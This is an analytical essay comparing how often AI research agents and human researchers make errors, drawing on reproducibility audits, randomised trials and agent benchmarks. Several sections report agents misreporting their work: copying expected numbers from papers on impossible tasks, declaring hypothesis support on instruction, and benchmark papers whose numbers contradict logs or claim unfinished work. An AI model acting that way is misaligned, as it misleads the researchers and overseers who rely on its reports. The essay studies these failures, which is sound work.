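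More capable models have been found to make more similar mistakes, which can make them less effective at checking each other, but they can still leave fewer errors undetected. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a standard formula to separate accuracy from correlation. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, they both accept a share *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.3, both models accept 3.7% of false claims. Suppose better models halve *p* to 5% while *r* doubles to 0.6. The second model then exposes only 38% of the first one's errors, down from 63%, but the share of false claims that both accept still falls to 3.1%.

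The same formula explains why using a checker from another model family may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The two models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families.

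Two studies of reviewing are more encouraging. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared which planted errors different AI systems caught in astrophysics papers. Two of the best systems caught citation and numerical errors almost independently of each other, so using both would catch errors that either one missed.

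The results for finished code were much worse. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge whether implementations were correct, and they were right 53% of the time. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. This was a crisp task, because hidden tests could determine which implementations were correct. On a fuzzy task, it would be difficult even to find out that the models were such poor reviewers.

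Comparing an agent's logs with its paper, as the audit agents in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) do, can also expose errors such as invented numbers. The comparison would be much less useful for finding a false assumption shared by ten papers, because every log could match its paper.

### Research without safe feedback

In most fields, reviewers do not have to catch every error, because later work exposes some of them. Physicists gave up the aether after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are relatively easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. They think alignment research is especially vulnerable to uncaught errors because the decisive test could itself be catastrophic.

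*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may provide little information about its effects on patients, while giving it to patients is informative but may kill them. Research that makes AI more capable has reasonably safe ways to get feedback. For example, a developer training a system to make money could start with a pretend trading account and move on to a real one. But the direct test of an alignment method for a superintelligent system would be to deploy the system and see whether it caused a disaster.

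Alignment researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. Deciding what this evidence implies about a more powerful system is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents would have to perform such tasks reliably the first time. An error could also spread, because agents that people wrongly approved would help assess the next generation.

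Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more optimistic about part of the work. Carlsmith expects people to be fairly good at evaluating much empirical alignment research because it looks like normal science, which they have a good record of evaluating. Even if they can tell whether an experiment on today's models was sound, they may not know whether the result will hold for much more capable ones, which Griffin identifies as a central disagreement. If models change gradually, a flawed method may fail first in a system too weak to do much harm, and researchers can correct it. But if a new model behaves unlike any of its predecessors, years of evidence could suddenly become misleading.

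Outside alignment research, there are usually more chances to discover an error that was missed at first. A chemist who follows a faulty AI-written procedure may discover the error when the reaction fails, so errors missed at the same rate would do less lasting damage.

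## How often human researchers make errors

Research by humans is the standard of comparison for AI research, and it contains many errors. Recent audits report errors in anywhere from a few per cent of published papers to nearly all of them, depending largely on what the auditors counted.

The largest audit, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), examined 4,452 articles from the five highest-ranked general-interest economics journals. Each article had a replication package with material such as the study's data and code. An AI workflow tried to repeat the calculations and compared the output with the published numbers. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

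The 78% includes articles whose only discrepancies are in an appendix, so it is not the share of articles that reached wrong conclusions. Economics articles also contain many numbers. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 296 table entries per paper in 48 economics and political science papers. If each entry independently had a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, 77% of papers that size would contain at least one wrong entry.

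Some of the flags may also be mistakes by the workflow. Schwartz and colleagues use the reproduction partly to check that the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, and they are still improving the workflow as they learn from individual cases. Their total of 3,460 is therefore not a count of wrong main results.

### Reproducing results from the same data

Reproducing a study means getting its published numbers again from the same data, while replicating it means testing the same claim on new data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They could obtain or reconstruct the data for only 182. Of the 143 papers they tested, they reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately.

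Much of the shortfall came from missing materials. When the original researchers had shared both data and code, 77% of papers reproduced precisely and 91% at least approximately, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). When the testers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, the figures fell to 11% and 38%. A mismatch in that second group could easily come from the rebuilding. For example, someone who cleans census records slightly differently will get different numbers, even if the original paper was right.

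Results can be reproduced more often for newer papers and for those in journals that require data sharing, as Miske and colleagues also found. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reproduced the results of 85% of 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023 in leading journals that require data sharing. The remaining 15% included studies with incomplete data or code, so that figure isn't an error rate either. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, used an AI workflow on 384 political science studies and fully reproduced 94.4% of the papers with accessible replication packages.

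These results look hard to reconcile with discrepancies in 78% of economics articles. Differences in how much of each paper the auditors checked may partly explain the gap. Miske and colleagues' work belonged to a programme that sampled particular claims from papers, while Schwartz and colleagues' workflow checks an entire article and its appendix for mismatches, so it has far more chances to find one.

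### Coding errors and choices of analysis

A paper's results can reproduce exactly and still be wrong, because running faulty code again gives the same faulty answer. The analysis in the earlier example, which merged hospital records by patient number, would pass a reproduction test, so someone has to read the code to find execution errors like this one.

Brodeur and colleagues checked 110 articles and found coding errors in about a quarter of them. The errors included wrongly defined variables and statistical models that differed from the ones in the paper. Some were serious, such as data with large numbers of duplicated observations, or code that mislabelled who had received the treatment for many or all of the observations. Brodeur and colleagues think a quarter is probably an underestimate, since many replication packages leave out the raw data or the code that cleaned it. Some teams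 also rewrote the analysis in different software. They found major differences from the original in three of 23 attempts and minor differences in ten.

When the teams reanalysed the same data with other reasonable choices, such as different control variables or a different sample, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The median effect in the reanalyses was almost exactly as large as the published one. Only three studies lost all their significant results, but this is a strict definition of failure, because a paper could lose its central finding and not count as a failure if a minor one stayed significant.

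An estimate can lose statistical significance under another reasonable analysis even if the original researchers made no mistake. The Center for Open Science describes a test in which at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, an inconclusive result or no effect in 24%, and the opposite conclusion in 2%. When capable analysts disagree this often, an auditor who accepts only one analysis as correct will count some legitimate choices as errors.

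A fragile result may or may not contain an error. Schwartz and colleagues tested 1,908 articles by removing small amounts of data, and in 963 of them, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. An estimate close to zero can change by that much without affecting the paper's argument. If the estimate is the main result, readers would want to know that it depends on one unit, but the calculation may still be correct.

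### Testing findings on new data

Replication gives the most pessimistic figures on whether findings hold up. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers, using new data or existing data that the original researchers had not used. The replications found a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original for 49% of the papers. Other definitions of a successful replication gave rates between 29% and 75%. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, was 0.10 in the replications, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

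A claim can fail on new data even if the original researchers made no error, so a failure rate of one half does not mean that half of them made errors. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their tests detect 80% of the real effects and wrongly report an effect for 5% of the false hypotheses, the usual tolerance. They get 80 correct positive results and 45 incorrect ones, so 36% of their positive results are false even though everyone did the work properly. If journals publish mainly positive results, many published claims will fail on new data.

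Chance failures in the replications themselves explain less. Most of Tyner and colleagues' replications were large enough to detect an effect of the published size almost every time. But the published sizes were probably too large, because a small study is more likely to reach significance when chance inflates its estimate. A replication can also fail because the new participants or circumstances differ in a way that matters. Some original studies undoubtedly contained method errors, but a replication rate does not distinguish those errors from these other causes.

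An AI agent that made only positive claims from small datasets would have the same problem, however carefully it wrote its code. The replication rate for human papers is therefore a fair benchmark for how often an agent's findings replicate, but not for how often its code has bugs.

### Mistakes in machine learning papers

Papers in machine learning also contain many mistakes. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from the leading conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. They told it to look only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty calculations and contradictions between text and tables, and to ignore subjective matters such as novelty or experimental design. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes, and a second removed those it classified as false alarms. The checker flagged an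 average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Just over half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics or formulas.

The checker marked a mistake as potentially substantive in far fewer papers: 24% at ICLR, 31% at NeurIPS and 36% at TMLR. Not all of these mistakes were severe, since the category includes anything that might seriously confuse a reader. One paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million, and both the checker and a human reviewer called this substantive because it could mislead people. Another paper had an invalid step in a theorem's proof, which is potentially more damaging.

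Bianchi and colleagues measured false alarms by examining all 316 mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 papers, and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. They measured misses by planting 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the planted mistakes. These figures suggest a true average of about 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60, or 6.5 mistakes per paper. The estimate is rough because the researchers judged the flagged mistakes themselves, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The 60 papers may also not be typical, since each contained at least one mistake that the checker had marked as substantive.

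Flagged mistakes rose from 3.8 per NeurIPS paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and from 4.1 per ICLR paper in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. Longer appendices do not fully explain the increase, because it also appeared when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of the NeurIPS papers. Bianchi and colleagues point to the pressure of a fast-growing field, in which annual submissions to ICLR rose from about 1,000 in 2018 to nearly 20,000 for 2026. Researchers writing the later papers could also use AI to write text and code, so the 2018 and 2021 figures are better baselines for human work.

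### Common slips and rare reversals

Across these audits, the share of papers with an error falls steeply as the definition of an error gets stricter.

| Audit | Papers | What counts | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,500 in machine learning | Any objective mistake flagged by the checker | 99% |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 4,452 in economics | Any discrepancy flagged in the article or appendix | 78% |
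| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,500 in machine learning | A potentially substantive mistake flagged by the checker | 27% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 110 in economics and political science | A coding error found by human teams | About 25% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 110 in economics and political science | Loss of every significant result on reanalysis | 3 papers |

The fields and methods differ, so the rows are not directly comparable, but the same drop occurs within individual audits. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes *The Economist* on a check of 100 newly accepted economics papers, which flagged 4,158 issues but found grave errors in only one paper in ten. Whether AI looks better or worse than people can therefore depend on which human figure is used. An agent with severe errors in 40% of its papers would look better than humans when compared with their rate for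 mistakes of any kind, but much worse when compared with their rate for grave ones.

### Published papers and first drafts

All these papers had been through revision and review, whereas an agent's paper is often a first draft. Suppose 30% of human first drafts contain a severe error, and revision and review fix two-thirds of those drafts before publication, leaving 10%. An agent with severe errors in 20% of its first drafts would look twice as unreliable as published human work, even though it makes severe errors less often than humans do in their first drafts.

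Publishing only some results can also make the published record less accurate. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, the researchers also obtain 875 negative results, of which only 20, or about 2%, are wrong. If a journal printed only the positive results, 36% of them would be false. Tyner and colleagues found signs of this preference in a sample of papers, where about 90% of the outcomes they collected were statistically significant. Published papers could therefore contain fewer coding mistakes than drafts but more false findings.

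A fair comparison with raw AI output would use human drafts, but researchers seldom release them. One partial substitute is to give many people the same task and collect their work before any referee sees it. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Pörtner describes a study in which 146 teams estimated the same causal effect. Their central estimates were broadly similar, but individual results varied widely. Giving the teams a shared research design made them agree less, partly because some teams did not follow it correctly. Agreement improved when the organisers also restricted how the teams could clean and prepare the data. Failing to follow the design is an execution error, like an AI agent departing from its instructions, and a reader of the finished papers might never notice it.

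Mathematicians often post papers online before refereeing. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes an AI check of 656 such papers from before August 2026. The check found no counterexample to the claims in 36% of them, small gaps in the wording in 28%, errors with a simple repair in 30%, and errors that required reworking a central claim in 6%. Among 137 papers from August and September, only two (1.5%) had errors that required reworking a central claim. Many mathematicians say they now run their drafts through an AI model before posting, which may explain the improvement. Even the earlier papers were not quite raw drafts, because their authors had already checked them.

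### Using AI checkers to set the baseline

Several of these figures come from AI checkers, because people cannot read thousands of papers closely. The figures deserve more trust when a person can easily confirm each reported error. Anyone can check whether a table contradicts the text, but it may take a specialist to judge how much a questionable assumption matters. Ratings of severity also depend on who makes them. In Bianchi and colleagues' validation, the checker rated 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive and the human reviewers rated 86 as substantive, but only 62 mistakes received that rating from both.

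AI checks of published papers in other fields have had mixed results. Castillo-Ramirez (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, 2026) used AI to check published mathematics papers and confirmed all five mistakes the AI flagged. An AI audit of astrophysics papers claimed to have found 872 major errors, but when Durrett (*In defense of astrophysics*, 2026) asked an astrophysicist to look at some of them, several turned out to be the AI's own mistakes.

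False alarms distort the count most when real errors are rare. If 5% of papers contain a severe error, and an AI checker flags 80% of those papers but also 10% of the sound ones, it will flag 13.5% of all papers. The apparent rate is nearly three times the true one, and about 70% of the flagged papers are sound. An AI error count that no one has confirmed is therefore least reliable for severe errors, which matter most to the comparison between AI systems and humans.

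Better checkers also find more errors in the same papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the best detection rate on its benchmark rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. Human papers audited with an old checker could easily look more accurate than AI papers audited with a new one. Bianchi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same checker for every year they compared.

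Using the same checker for human and AI papers would also help, but it might be better at finding one group's mistakes than the other's. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. If a checker misses the mistakes that a similar model makes, human papers will look worse by comparison. People would need to check a sample of its flags in each group and search some of the papers it passed for errors it missed.

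## Experiments that give people and AI the same research task

The fairest way to compare people with AI is to give both the same task, materials and deadline, then mark their work the same way. Researchers have mostly done this for single parts of the research process, and often with models that developers have since replaced. Several newer studies test current agents, but compare them with published results or work that people did years earlier. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave recent agents problems that human teams had also worked on, but those were complete projects, which are harder to mark.

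RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, was an early test that gave agents and human experts the same AI research tasks. Which group did better depended on the time allowed. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise such tests as showing that agents of that period did better than experts when both had little time and worse when both had a lot. Agents write and run code much faster than people, which probably helps them most when time is short. A score at a fixed deadline also mixes speed with accuracy, because an expert who runs out of time can get the same score as one who makes a mistake.

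People also outscored AI agents on PaperBench, a test of replicating machine learning papers from scratch. On the part of the test that people also took, they scored 41%, while the best agent tested in early 2025 scored 27%. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a similar result for research ideas. Reviewers judged a language model's ideas more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. After experts carried out both kinds of ideas, the model's advantage disappeared and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher, apparently because some weaknesses in an idea become visible only when somebody tries it.

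### A randomised trial with the ChatGPT of 2024

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at seven events between February and November 2024. The organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams, and each team to one of three sets of rules. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, and could not read the article or look at its code and data themselves.

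Each team received a published social science article with its data and code. It had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results by running the original code, find coding errors, and propose and run up to two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds up. At each event, the organisers used two articles containing errors that they had already found but not made public.

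| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

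Human-only and AI-assisted teams were about equally good at reproducing results, but only 13 of the 35 AI-led teams succeeded. These figures measure capability more than error, because a team that cannot get the code to run knows it has failed.

The search for coding errors is more relevant to how much people can trust checked work. The organisers counted an error as major if it could affect the claims being tested, for example a wrongly built outcome variable. Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams and about seven times as many as AI-led teams. Both differences are statistically significant, but the human-only teams varied widely, and those using the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than all the other groups. A few strong teams may therefore account for much of the gap. AI-assisted teams found slightly more minor errors,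 though that difference could easily be chance. ChatGPT may have drawn people's attention to small slips and away from the logic of the analysis, but the trial did not test this.

The average team missed about 85% of the known errors. AI-led teams missed about 15 percentage points more than human-only teams, which implies that even the human-only teams missed nearly four in five. The main problem for AI-led teams was that many of them found no errors, though they did not report significantly more false errors than the other teams.

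The trial is out of date as evidence of what AI can do. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the AI-led teams spent the day passing files and error messages to a chatbot, whereas a current agent opens the files and fixes the errors itself. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues regard the 37% as a probable lower bound on what a better-designed system could have done. The trial also used only 12 articles, and participants became co-authors however well they performed, so some may not have tried very hard. The result for AI-assisted teams may be less dated, because it concerns how people behave when they can rely on an AI system. A better model would give them better advice, but they might also check that advice less.

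More recent AI reviewers still notice different problems from people. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), human reviewers and four versions of an AI reviewer examined the same 72 data-analysis projects. Each version raised only about a third of the issues that the human reviewers raised. The simplest version raised six or seven major issues per project that the human reviewer did not, while the human reviewer raised five to nine that none of the AI versions mentioned. An issue that only one side raised may be a real error or a false alarm, so these counts do not show which reviewers were more accurate.

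### Current agents with the original code

Agents have become much better at the trial's first task. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents by giving them the data and code from 54 papers and asking for 221 specific results. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the results right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every result right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%.

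The per-paper figures are more comparable to the trial's 37%, although the papers and questions were different. No human group took this test, but the researchers had run the original code by hand three times and, apart from ten tasks they knew to be impossible, kept only results that came out the same each time. People with enough time had therefore reproduced every result that the agents could have reproduced, and Claude Code still made at least one mistake on about a fifth of the papers.

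Small error rates again add up across the tasks in a paper. If errors were independent, 93.4% accuracy per task, with about four tasks per paper, would leave 76% of papers without a mistake, close to the 78.0% that Claude Code achieved. The same calculation gives 14% for Codex, far below its actual 35.8%. Codex's failures were concentrated in certain papers, probably because a single obstacle, such as a missing software package, could block every task for a paper.

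The two agents also failed in different ways. Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks and a wrong answer on about 20%. Claude Code always gave an answer, so all of its failures were wrong answers that a user might have believed. It gave wrong answers on 6.6% of tasks, about a third of Codex's rate.

The ten impossible tasks, for which data or code was missing, tested whether an agent would report that it could not get a result. Both agents did so every time when they had only the replication files. When Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues also gave them the published paper, overall accuracy rose slightly, but Claude Code handled only 63% of the impossible tasks correctly and Codex 90%. In the other cases, the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper, which is an integrity failure.

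In another version, the agents had the paper and were told to prefer analyses that matched its results. Claude Code then handled 70% of the impossible tasks correctly and Codex 60%. The instruction seems to have made Codex do worse, but Claude Code had done no better with the paper alone, so seeing the answer was enough to cause the problem for that agent. All these percentages are rough because there were only ten such tasks, each run three times.

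Access to the answer can also inflate an agent's score, because the agent can report the published number without recalculating it to check it. In an older test, CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both reproduced all 28 social science papers when they could see the titles and authors. After the researchers removed that information, Claude Code fully reproduced 81% and Codex 69%.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

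Kohler and colleagues asked agents to write the analysis themselves, which is closer to doing research than getting existing code to run. They used 48 economics and political science papers whose results people had already reproduced. For each paper, a language model extracted a description of the methods and copied the tables with the numbers removed. The agents received this description, the empty tables and the data, and had to write code that filled in the tables. They never saw the paper, its results or the original code.

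Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. The agents' regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is related to another, had the same sign as the published ones 75% to 91% of the time. Always guessing "positive" would have matched 68% of the time. The best and worst combinations both used GPT-5.4, in different scaffolds. The better scaffold used far more computation and read many more files, which may explain some of the difference.

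A stricter test than matching the sign is whether a coefficient falls within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, the range that researchers usually report as the 95% confidence interval. Among the coefficients that the agents produced, over 80% of the best agent's and more than half of the worst agent's passed this test. The best agent produced 86% of the coefficients it was asked for, so roughly 70% of the total passed. Most of the very large misses seemed to be differences of units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data, which are easy to spot.

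To find out why results differed, Kohler and colleagues had an AI model compare each agent's code with the original code. It attributed the largest share of the differences to what they call "original errors" and the second largest to the agents. The strongest agents' own errors accounted for a relatively small share.

"Original error" mostly means that the paper left out a detail, not that its finding was false. For example, one paper did not explain how the data recorded party membership, and an agent assumed that the code 100 stood for Democrats when the correct code was 200. A person working from the same description would also have had to guess, though a careful one might have told the reader so. Stronger agents had fewer differences of this kind because they guessed right more often. The category therefore depends partly on the agent's skill, even though it is named for an error in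 the paper.

The causes assigned to the differences are also uncertain. Human auditors agreed that 49 of 53 differences were real, but they confirmed the stated cause for only 33 of those 49 and were unsure about ten of the other 16. The share attributed to the agents also changed when another AI model assigned the causes. It is therefore reasonably clear that incomplete papers caused many of the failures, but less clear how small the agents' share was.

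Agents also gave different answers when they repeated the same task. Kohler and colleagues had two of them rebuild 20 of the papers three times. Most tables got a similar grade each time, but the same coefficient differed between two runs by more than 1.96 standard errors in 25% to 32% of cases. A researcher would have to run an agent at least twice to see this instability and know which numbers to check.

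A second study found that AI agents reproduced results far less accurately without the original code. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked newer versions of Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from a study of immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, both agents matched every coefficient. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% exactly on average, and Codex matched 39% at best, in a version of the test that also gave it the published results. The agents did much better on the direction and statistical significance of the effects, which they got right for 69% and 78% of the coefficients when given only the methods. The original paper had left several choices unexplained, including how to treat the value 999,996, which marked a missing answer about household income.

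### Many analysts with the same question

In the same study, the agents also did a more open task from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, 73 teams of researchers had all used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each attempted the task 20 times, designing the analysis, writing the code and stating a conclusion. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues compared these runs with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random.

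For most outcomes, the agents' estimates were distributed much like those of the human teams. Like the teams, the agents seldom concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Claude Code did so in two of 20 runs and Codex in three of 20, compared with eight of 72 human teams. Nobody knows the true answer, so these similarities don't show whether the agents or the teams were accurate.

The agents also differed from one another. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. Claude Code's models were about as varied as the human teams', while Codex's were much more alike. Both agents chose from a narrower range of countries than people did, and the choice of countries had caused much of the disagreement among the human teams. An error in the usual choice of countries would therefore be more likely to affect every agent.

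The agents differed most in how they responded to instructions. Telling them that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy hardly changed their estimates or conclusions. But when the researchers told them to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code reported support for it in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, even though its estimates barely changed. The number of Codex runs reporting support rose only from three to five.

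Claude Code's change is an error of interpretation, which checking the calculations would miss. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues attribute it partly to Claude Code's plans, 12 of which set no rule for deciding whether the results supported the hypothesis. But at least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have declared support, so missing rules cannot fully explain the change. The human teams never received such an instruction, so the experiment does not show whether people would have resisted it better.

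Analyses that reviewers consider sound can also reach opposite conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing personas analysed four datasets and reached diverging conclusions. AI and human reviewers found no major methodological errors in most of the analyses, but the human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also worked from a summary of each analysis, not its code, so they could not have caught a bug that the summary left out.

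*When AI Analysts Disagree* gives a better idea of how much agents' disagreements come from choices and how much from execution errors. It gave 150 Claude agents six questions about financial markets, following the design of a study with 164 human teams. The agents disagreed because of the same kinds of choices as people, but over a narrower range. On the question about trading volume, whether they measured it in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in their estimates. Agents that made the same choice got almost the same number, so execution errors contributed very little to the variation.

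The disagreement barely changed when the agents reviewed one another's reports. It fell sharply only when they saw the five top-rated reports, and they seemed to reach agreement largely by imitation.

### Repeated mistakes in patient data

When the right answer is known, repeated runs can show whether an agent makes the same mistake each time. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested this on data from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In nine runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 only proposed research questions. In another nine it planned and carried out an analysis, and in nine more it followed a detailed plan that the researchers had written. The researchers compared the results with the original study, but no human analysts repeated the task.

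All nine of the agent's own plans chose the right statistical framework, but the code was often wrong. In two of the three modes, every run set the boundary of the patient group incorrectly, using a condition like "more than" where the original had one like "at least". Each of these six runs silently dropped the same 184 eyes from the main analysis, leaving 5,794 instead of 5,978, and a run in the third mode arrived at the same wrong number. Rerunning the agents revealed the unstable coefficients in Kohler and colleagues' experiment, but a majority vote over these nine runs would have selected the wrong number.

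The researchers' detailed plan fixed the boundary mistake in seven of the eight runs that finished, but the agent made a new error in all eight. It included the number of eye injections in the statistical model, although the plan had told it not to and explained why. In the original study, eyes that could read five more letters on the chart at the start reached good vision at a rate about 43% higher. Four of the eight runs gave estimates close to that figure, and the other four gave estimates between 22% and 26%. Someone who saw only the results would have had no reason to doubt the lower estimates.

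The agent made a more serious error in one run. It split the patients' records into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949, and its results implied that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. The agent called this result paradoxical but reported it with confidence. Of the 17 written summaries the researchers evaluated, eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor problems and two had errors that could mislead a clinician.

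Most of the summaries matched the code's output, so the agent rarely invented numbers. It accurately reported the results of faulty analyses, so finding most of these mistakes required reading the code.

The agent also did not test whether its statistical model suited the data. The model assumes that each factor has the same proportional effect throughout the follow-up period, and none of the original runs checked this. The agent was able to run such checks, and did so in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers later told it to. The original human analysis had broken the same assumption and had also failed to account for multiple records from the same patient. The agent made the same omission, which would have counted as correct in a comparison with the published numbers.

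## Graded tests of complete research projects

In the macular degeneration experiment, the agent mostly reported its results accurately but made mistakes in the analysis behind them. Agents that take a question through to a finished paper often also misreport what they did. The most detailed evidence comes from *Into the Unknown*, an October 2026 benchmark in which nine agents each attempted the same 15 open research problems.

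Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the problems as unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One problem was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a task description that stated all the conditions. The agents could use the internet, had no time limit, and could revise their work for up to five rounds.

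### What the gates measure

An AI judge checked each submission against three gates. The integrity gate requires honest reporting, so every number must trace to a log and the method in the paper must match the code. The completeness gate requires files such as training logs and a plan dated before the evaluation. The sufficiency gate requires the submission to meet the scientist's conditions for success. A submission passes a gate only if it meets all of that gate's criteria.

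None of the 135 submissions passed all three gates. The integrity gate stopped 114 of them (84%). Only one submission was complete, and none met all of a scientist's conditions for success.

The completeness and sufficiency results are weak evidence about error rates. The judge found inadequate files or records in 128 of the 135 submissions, which makes a paper harder to check but not wrong. Missing a scientific target, as 83 submissions did, is not an error if the agent reports it honestly. Some of the targets may also be out of reach for anyone, since nobody had pursued these directions before.

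The integrity failures are more informative. In 90 submissions, the paper did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that had not been completed. Many submissions had several of these faults. In 23 submissions, agents used held-out test data during development, the leakage error described earlier, and in 21 they drew misleading comparisons or conclusions. Only two submissions presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

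Some of these failures are small. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the judge's verdicts one criterion at a time and found papers that claimed 400 passes through the training data where the logs showed 320, and ten repeat runs where the agent had done nine. Such errors would seldom change a main result. The gate does not grade severity, so 84% is not a rate of severe errors.

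The rule that a paper must meet every criterion also makes the failure rate look worse. The submissions failed 469 of 2,376 integrity criteria, or about 20%, and each faced an average of 18. If failures were independent, an agent that met 98% of the criteria would pass with about two-thirds of its papers, while an agent that met 65% would pass about once in 2,000 attempts.

Agents wrote all 135 papers, so the results do not show how many human papers would fail the same gate, though quite a few might. Brodeur and colleagues found published economics articles whose code used a different statistical model from the one in the text, which would count here as a mismatch between paper and code. For a fair comparison, scientists would need to write some of the follow-ups under the same instructions, and the same judge would need to grade them.

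### Whether stronger agents failed less

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity gate (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Scientists' criteria met, including required files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
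| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

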